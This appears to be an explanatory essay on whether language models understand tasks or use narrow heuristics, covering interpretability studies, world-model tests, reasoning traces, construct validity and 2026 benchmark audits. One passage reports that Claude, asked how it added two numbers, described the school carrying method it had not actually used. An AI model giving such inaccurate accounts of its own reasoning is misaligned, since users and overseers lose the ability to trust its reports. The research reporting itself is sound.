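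To check that the neurons had the effects their patterns suggested, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on questions that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other questions. Switching off neurons of several types that fit a particular question lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated ones.

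In a sample of 100 questions, those the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of matching rules. The total support those neurons gave the correct answer was slightly lower on the questions it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also tracked how these neurons developed in another model, Pythia-6.9B. The heuristics appeared gradually, with no sign of the switch between methods seen in modular addition. But Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right after training, so its history does not show whether a model that becomes good at arithmetic makes such a switch.

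Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One combines rough values, such as "about 40" and "about 60", and arrives at around 92. The other uses only the last digits and finds that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the detailed account of this research, describes part of the second path as a lookup table. One entry becomes active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5.

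When asked how it had got 95 as the answer to an addition problem, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. A model can therefore answer correctly and still misdescribe how it reached the answer.

Anthropic's researchers traced these paths through a simpler substitute for parts of the model, so the division into two paths may partly reflect the substitute. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, tried the technique on a GPT-2 mechanism that other researchers had already described. The company found meaningful structure, but also hints that the substitute divides up a calculation differently than the model does.

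### When narrow rules add up to a general method

A collection of narrow rules can be hard to distinguish from an algorithm. Claude adds numbers using two paths, one that estimates the total and one that finds its last digit. If the last digit were always correct and the estimate were always off by less than 5, the two paths would always give the right answer, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit. They would then be an exact algorithm, though not the one taught in schools. If the estimate were further off, the answer would be wrong by a multiple of ten.

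The modular addition network would also look like a bag of heuristics to someone who examined its neurons one at a time, since most respond to a simple repeating pattern. The general method becomes visible only when one works out how the neurons combine. The neuron types in Llama 3 therefore do not rule out a general method. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose types people can recognise, which may not be the best way to divide up what the model does.

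Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three mid-sized language models do have such a method. These models represent numbers along a helix, a path that rises with the size of the number while going round in circles. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, one circle repeats every ten numbers, which gives the last digit, and another every two, which separates odd from even. When the researchers changed the activations to match another number's position on the helix, the model's answer changed. They propose that the models add by combining two helices, much as the small network added angles. Nikankin and colleagues, commenting on an earlier finding of repeating number patterns, consider such patterns only part of the mechanism.

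A general method should also be useful for more than one kind of question. Goodfire reports that when Llama 3.1 8B calculates which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. A set of rules about months would not need to convert them to numbers.

Researchers can also miss a general method by analysing the network in the wrong way. Earlier studies of networks that had learned to multiply on a clock face found a much messier pattern than for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the pattern looked messy because those studies used an analysis suited to addition. On a seven-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock. An analysis based on exponents reveals the same kind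 of orderly structure as in addition.

The evidence that these language models do not use the school method is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lack any general method. Llama 3 may be unable to use the school method directly, because it processes each number up to 999 as a single unit instead of as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process digits separately might work differently.

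### Accurate routes from an incoherent map

An incomplete set of narrow rules fails to match the general rule in the cases it doesn't cover, and a well-designed test can find those cases without looking inside the model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a simple game to explain why ordinary tests miss them. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

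They then trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from slight variations on them and a third from random routes. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time. On new journeys, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should also allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different corners, it should identify the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues tested both abilities. They also replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones to see whether the models could still reach the destination.

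| Training routes | Same continuations from the same place | Differences found between places | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Varied | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

A map drawn from the third model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A map drawn from correct routes, with errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the model's false map.

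The same-place test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not after the other. The model trained on random routes failed this test half the time. Yet 97% of its routes were valid even with half the turns replaced, so its flawed map was evidently good enough for most detours.

The model trained on random routes probably did better because those routes include many turns that shortest routes leave out. It also had more training data, but the model trained on varied routes, which was the same size, had far more data than the first model and did no better. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on artificial games did much better on these tests than one trained on championship games.

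A simple classifier could identify the current intersection from each taxi model's activations more than 90% of the time. But finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it consistently, which interventions can help test.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. The researchers trained one on simulated orbits until it could predict planets' paths in unfamiliar solar systems, then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict gravitational force. Its force predictions were poor, although a model that had learned Newton's law should have generalised correctly from these examples. The formulas that best fitted its predictions were nonsensical and differed from one part of the data to another.

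Predicting orbits may not require a concept of force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, so a model that had learned Kepler's rules could have a general account of orbits and still fail this test. The result is evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task, but it is weaker evidence that the model predicted orbits with narrow rules. Transfer still matters in practice. Vafa and colleagues found that models whose generalisations fitted the underlying system better also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on that system.

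### A spectrum from pattern recognition to step-by-step reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can apply a small rule at each step, without needing one rule for the whole problem. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, place these two approaches at opposite ends of a spectrum, based on how much earlier text a model needs to predict the next token.

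If each token depends only on a short stretch of recent text, the model can learn the possible transitions from one stretch to the next and chain them into solutions it has never seen. For example, with two possible symbols, each depending on the previous four, there are only 2⁵ = 32 transitions but more than 10¹⁵ sequences of 50 symbols. If each token depends on much more of the earlier text, training cannot cover all the combinations, and the model has to rely on overall resemblance to its training examples.

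Nadgir and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 50,000 equations, such as

−4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122.

One version wrote each operation followed by the new equation, so after "subtract 10 from both sides" it wrote −4(2*x* + 13) = −132. The new equation contains everything needed for the next step. A second version wrote only the operations, and a third gave only the answer. The researchers also tested the first two versions after replacing some of their operations with random ones, such as "add 5 to both sides". Adding 5 to both sides leaves the solution unchanged, but a model that follows its own steps has to undo the addition.

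| Model's output before the answer | Accuracy | Correct answers, 20% chance of a random operation | Correct answers, 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and equations | 97.3% | 333 | 190 |
| Operations only | 58.7% | 473 | 428 |
| Nothing | 56.4% | not reported | not reported |

Writing the operations without the equations was hardly better than writing nothing. The operations-only version handled random operations better, but apparently because its answers depended little on its written steps. Without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect reasoning, and with interference the share reached 35%. For the version that wrote the equations, the shares were zero and at most 3%.

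When a model follows the steps closely, an error in one equation carries over to the next. When the researchers inserted an equation from another problem, the first version tended to solve that problem instead. This fits Akimitsu's finding that models reasoned coherently from a wrong starting point. Nadgir and colleagues suggest training models to write out the current state at moderate intervals, as a compromise between accuracy and robustness.

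For the version that wrote every equation, accuracy was mostly stable up to 12 operations, the most in its training data, but fell significantly beyond that. It had not learned a procedure that works for equations of any length.

Longer output alone does not explain the benefit of writing out the state. In a second experiment, models answered questions about what characters in a story believed. A version that tracked everyone's beliefs and the relevant objects scored 86.6%, while one that retold the story and noted only the changes scored 43.8%. The second version's reasoning was about three quarters as long as the first's.

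Larger models also seem to depend mostly on recent text. Nadgir and colleagues limited two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, to the question and the latest part of their reasoning. With about a tenth of the usual reasoning visible, both kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%.

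These experiments show how much earlier text the models need, but not how they carry out each step. Solving the equation above involves calculations such as −122 − 10, which a model might do with many narrow rules, as Llama 3 appears to do. So a model can follow a general procedure from one step to the next and still use heuristics within each step.

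## What a benchmark score shows about understanding

Working out a network's method from its activations takes a lot of effort, and outsiders cannot do it for models whose developers keep the weights private. Most claims that a model understands a task therefore rest on its scores. The argument is that the task requires understanding and the model does it well, so the model understands it. The first premise is weak, because a model can also score well by using a heuristic. The strength of the argument depends on how likely a model would be to get the same score without understanding the task.

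### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a model uses either the rule that defines the task or a particular heuristic. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two after a test:

P(real rule | score) / P(heuristic | score) = [P(score | real rule) / P(score | heuristic)] × [P(real rule) / P(heuristic)].

The last factor is the odds before the test. The factor before it, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the score is if the model uses the real rule than if it uses the heuristic. If this ratio is 1, even a high score leaves the odds unchanged.

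The probabilities in this table are invented. They describe a model that had a 20% chance of using the real rule before either test.

| Result | Probability with the real rule | Probability with the heuristic | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the real rule after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 94% on an in-distribution test | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 23% |
| At least 90% on a challenge set, half of it contradicting cases | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 94% |

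The first ratio is close to 1 because the heuristic gives the right answer on nearly all of an in-distribution test. Adding more tests of this kind helps less if the same heuristic works on all of them, because the results are then not independent. Ten results with a ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 6 only if they were independent.

The ratio of 60 applies only to the comparison with the named heuristic. A model that has trained on similar items may do well on the challenge set without having the general rule, as BERT did on HANS after retraining. If such a model had the same 60% chance of scoring 90% as a model with the real rule, the ratio between those two explanations would be 1. The score would then be no evidence against training on similar items, even though it is strong evidence against the heuristic. Choices-only and other partial-input tests help with part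 of this calculation because they indicate how high a model can score without the information the task supposedly requires.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have always faced a similar problem in testing personality and intelligence, which they cannot measure directly. They call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. A test's construct validity is how well its scores support claims about the construct. One group of researchers holds that benchmark scores mean little without evidence of construct validity.

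In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task itself. This requires a test to cover the full range of relevant language and skills, and to be free enough of artefacts that no model can approach human scores without those skills, so that P(score | heuristic) is low. They knew of no simple way to check whether a benchmark meets this standard. They also wanted reliable labels, enough items to detect real differences, and no reward for harmful social biases. They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all these criteria.

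Many researchers responded to easy benchmarks by collecting only items that a current model got wrong. Bowman and Dahl thought this was the wrong solution. This method can remove whole skills from a test because the chosen model already has them. It can also reward a new model for making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test includes only items the old model got wrong.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed how the builders of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences justified their tests. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered only what the papers reported, so a benchmark without such evidence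 may still be valid. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate.

One of their examples shows how an ordinary source of questions can favour a heuristic. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that can handle only such numbers might score well, and the test would not reveal the model's errors on larger ones.

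Bean and colleagues also assessed GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems. They judged it generally valid as a test of such problems, although they thought leaked questions had probably raised scores over time. They were more doubtful about the broader claim that a GSM8K score measures logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Results from several benchmarks can help establish validity. If different tests of mathematical reasoning measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together across models, which psychologists call convergent validity. The scores should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats both as the core of construct validity. However, agreement between tests does not rule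 out a heuristic. SNLI and MNLI both contain giveaway words left by crowd workers, so a model that relies on those words could do well on both.

Even small faults in a benchmark's questions can affect how models compare. Balepur and colleagues checked 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for 19 kinds of writing error, such as unclear wording or implausible wrong answers. Models tended to score lower on questions with several errors, and removing flawed questions changed the ranking of models more than removing random ones did. The error counts are approximate, because the language model used to find writing errors agreed with human judgements 81% of the time. Repairing a benchmark can also introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro made an older test harder by adding wrong answers written by a language model, but some of those "wrong" answers were correct.

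### Failures of outdated models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers trying to counter hype often made current systems seem less capable than they were. His main example was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added misleading text to passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The additions made the leading models, but not people, answer incorrectly. Later papers cited this result as a weakness of current systems, even though models had improved considerably since the study. The table shows F1 scores, which give partial credit for partly correct answers, on the original test and two altered versions.

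| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On both altered versions, XLNet fell short of a perfect score by about half as much as ReasoNet. Citing the 2017 figures as typical of neural networks in 2021 was therefore misleading. But XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the first altered version than on the original, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared.

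Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT. Careful analysis takes time, but comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones gives a distorted picture. Later, the o1 preview avoided most of GPT-4's trouble with rare tasks but was still sensitive to improbable answers, so researchers have to retest each weakness instead of assuming it has persisted or gone.

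A low score can also be uninformative if researchers built the test entirely from the model's own errors. Any model that makes errors would score zero on such a test, whether it is nearly perfect or very poor, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 1. Bowman adds that people often disagree about the right answer for good reasons, so one could make a test on which a careful person also scores zero. HANS does not have this problem, because McCoy and colleagues chose its sentences to contradict particular heuristics, whether or not a given model got them wrong.

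Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He thought reports of failures need these details more than reports of successes do, because developers try to preserve successes from one generation to the next and remove failures.

### Competence and performance in comparisons with people

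A failure may also reflect the conditions of a test. Psychologists routinely distinguish competence from performance, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines should do the same. For example, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them an object that seems to float. They apparently drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, and the looking test does not require them to use their hands.

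A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees cannot speak English, but that might be due only to the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, and adapting the task to each. Zhou and Firestone used the second approach to study image classifiers, which confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would normally describe such a pattern as bars and swirls, but a classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels. When given a similar choice, people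 agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

Some failures remain after such adjustments. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them performed at or near chance. People find this task easy, and they had the same two possible answers as the networks. Firestone accepts this as evidence of a real difference between people and those networks.

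Firestone's treatment of another example is less convincing. Many image networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which texture no longer predicted the label, it learned to use shape. Firestone takes this to mean that such networks can classify by shape but had not needed to. But retraining changed the network, so the experiment shows only that a network of this design can learn to use shape, not that the original network already could. The original network also still gives the wrong answer, which is what matters to someone relying on it.

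Comparisons between models and people can also mislead by overestimating human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Crowd workers made many mistakes on HANS, so we can't assume that people would score 100% on a benchmark.

### Rival meanings of "understanding"

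Researchers disagree partly about what a score would have to show. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer associate human understanding with concepts, meaning mental models of things and their causes. With relatively little experience, people can use these mental models to predict what will happen in new situations, imagine alternatives and explain their reasoning. In their account, a language model might get the same answers from an enormous number of statistical correlations.

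A test of argument comprehension illustrates the danger of relying on scores. One argument in the test holds that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the right to vote for life, and that felons should therefore be allowed to vote. The model has to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fits the argument. BERT came close to human performance on this dataset. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the answer. When they changed the dataset to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

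Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if correlations on a very large scale gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding. That depends on the definition. The working definition used for NLI and object recognition requires a model's answer to depend on the relation that the task is about. Under that definition, a method that is right on every possible case is not a heuristic, even if it is nothing like human thought. For someone who thinks understanding requires human-like concepts, even a perfect score would not settle the question.

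Under some definitions, no benchmark score could show understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition but points out that it has no implications for how well a model will do on text-only tasks. Benchmark scores therefore neither refute nor support Bender and Koller's argument. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) tries to make the question easier to test with a framework in which researchers specify the questions, answers and explanations that would count as understanding in a given area, though it does not claim to settle the debate.

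### Rankings on new data

The strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks comes from researchers who built new tests and gave them to old models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), they followed the original procedures for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new score was approximately

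new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

By this formula, a model that scored 70% on the original test would score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A 10-point improvement on the original test thus corresponds to an improvement of about 11 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops occurred because the new pictures were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate pictures for ImageNet, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. If the drops had occurred because researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the same test pictures, later models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than earlier ones. Chance was also too small an effect to explain the drops.

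In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar regularities in a much larger study of more than 3,000 trained models. They transformed the scores to spread out values close to 0% and 100%, then measured how well a straight line related the models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on newly collected images, R² was 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For satellite images from later years, judged by the worst-scoring region of the world, it was 0.984.

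These results are good evidence that benchmarks can identify the better of two models, even when conditions change, but weaker evidence about how the models work. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding similar ones in the training set, fell on the same line as deep networks. A heuristic can also keep working on a new test. If nearly all the cows in the new pictures stand on grass, models that detect grass will keep their place in the ranking.

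The relation does not always hold when conditions change more. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data, where staining and imaging methods differed. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new one. The accuracy of the 100 BERT models trained on MNLI varied similarly on HANS.

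Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even do worse on other data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. They report that it can also happen when a spurious feature overshadows a more complex one that determines the label. For linear classifiers, they proved a lower limit on the error under certain conditions. Their result shows that models are not guaranteed to keep their ranking on other data, but it does not show how often rankings change in practice.

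### Three benchmarks in 2026

SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source projects and checks a model's solution by running tests on the code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of it and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the audit found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

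The two faults affect scores in opposite directions, but both make it harder to distinguish ability from memory. A faulty test can lower a score by rejecting a correct solution, while exposure in training can raise it by letting a model recall a solution. OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found faults in 59.4% of them, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. OpenAI had selected problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% rate may not apply to the rest. The audit shows that failing a faulty problem or solving a remembered one is not good evidence about a model's ability. It does not show that models solve software problems with a heuristic.

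A different problem with ARC-AGI-3 is that its results depend heavily on the software around the model. The test places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to work out what to do. People can solve all of them. The April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score of any leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing earlier information.

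The foundation uses the lower figure, 62.7%, to compare models because it comes from the same set-up for all of them. The higher figure, 99.9%, indicates what Astra can do with additional support. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference must come from the test conditions. The 62.7% alone would therefore have been poor evidence that Astra lacked the ability to solve the rest. The 99.9% is a result for the model and the software together, and the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

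Unfamiliar environments make it harder to succeed by remembering solutions, so these scores are better evidence of flexible problem-solving than a high score on a public exam. But neither score separates cases where a particular heuristic works from cases where it fails. Astra could score 99.9% here and still give the usual answer to an altered version of a familiar riddle.

Research-level mathematics problems are also hard to solve with a simple heuristic, especially if the answer is not one of a few options. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's hardest set of such problems. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version that month and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. A benchmark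 is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them.

The scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been due to faulty questions, but the corrections are unlikely to account for most of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

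Saturation shows that a test has become too easy for models, but they may still make errors on similar problems. If a model answers *n* independent problems without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, or about 7% for 43 problems. A model can also reach a correct final answer through an incomplete argument. And a model that solves research problems may still make mistakes on much easier questions where a familiar approach gives the wrong answer. FrontierMath was not designed to test for these mistakes.

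### Evidence that would strengthen a claim of understanding

Separate scores for supporting and contradicting cases would help most when researchers already suspect a particular heuristic, because a model relying on it would be unlikely to score well on both. When nobody knows which heuristic to look for, Bean and colleagues recommend examining a model's errors to see whether they are associated with something other than the ability being tested, such as an answer format or an unusual word. A score that stays high across questions grouped by these features is better evidence of the ability than the same average without a breakdown.

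Minimal pairs guard against rewarding a model that has only changed its preferred answer, if researchers use a score such as consistency or selectivity, which gives no credit for always choosing the same answer. They also help researchers find models that seem to do well but become unreliable after minor changes to the question. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes this kind of failure from plain inability.

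Fresh items make it less likely that a model has remembered the answers, so Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to keep some items private. New items from the same source usually have the same mix of common and rare cases as the old ones, so a stronger test would also include constructions, subjects or settings that were rare in the original. The number of contradicting cases also matters, because a model that gets 30 out of 30 right could still be wrong on up to about 10% of such cases. If it gets 300 out of 300 right, that limit falls to about 1%.

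Human results on the same items help separate a model's weaknesses from flaws in the test. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that comparing algorithms with people requires measuring the people as rigorously as the algorithms. Researchers should report who took the test, what instructions they received and how much time they had, and give people and models equivalent information. If people who know the task also fail an item, the model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the rule. If people do equally well on both members of a minimal pair and the model does well on only one, the model's failure on the other is much harder to blame on the question.
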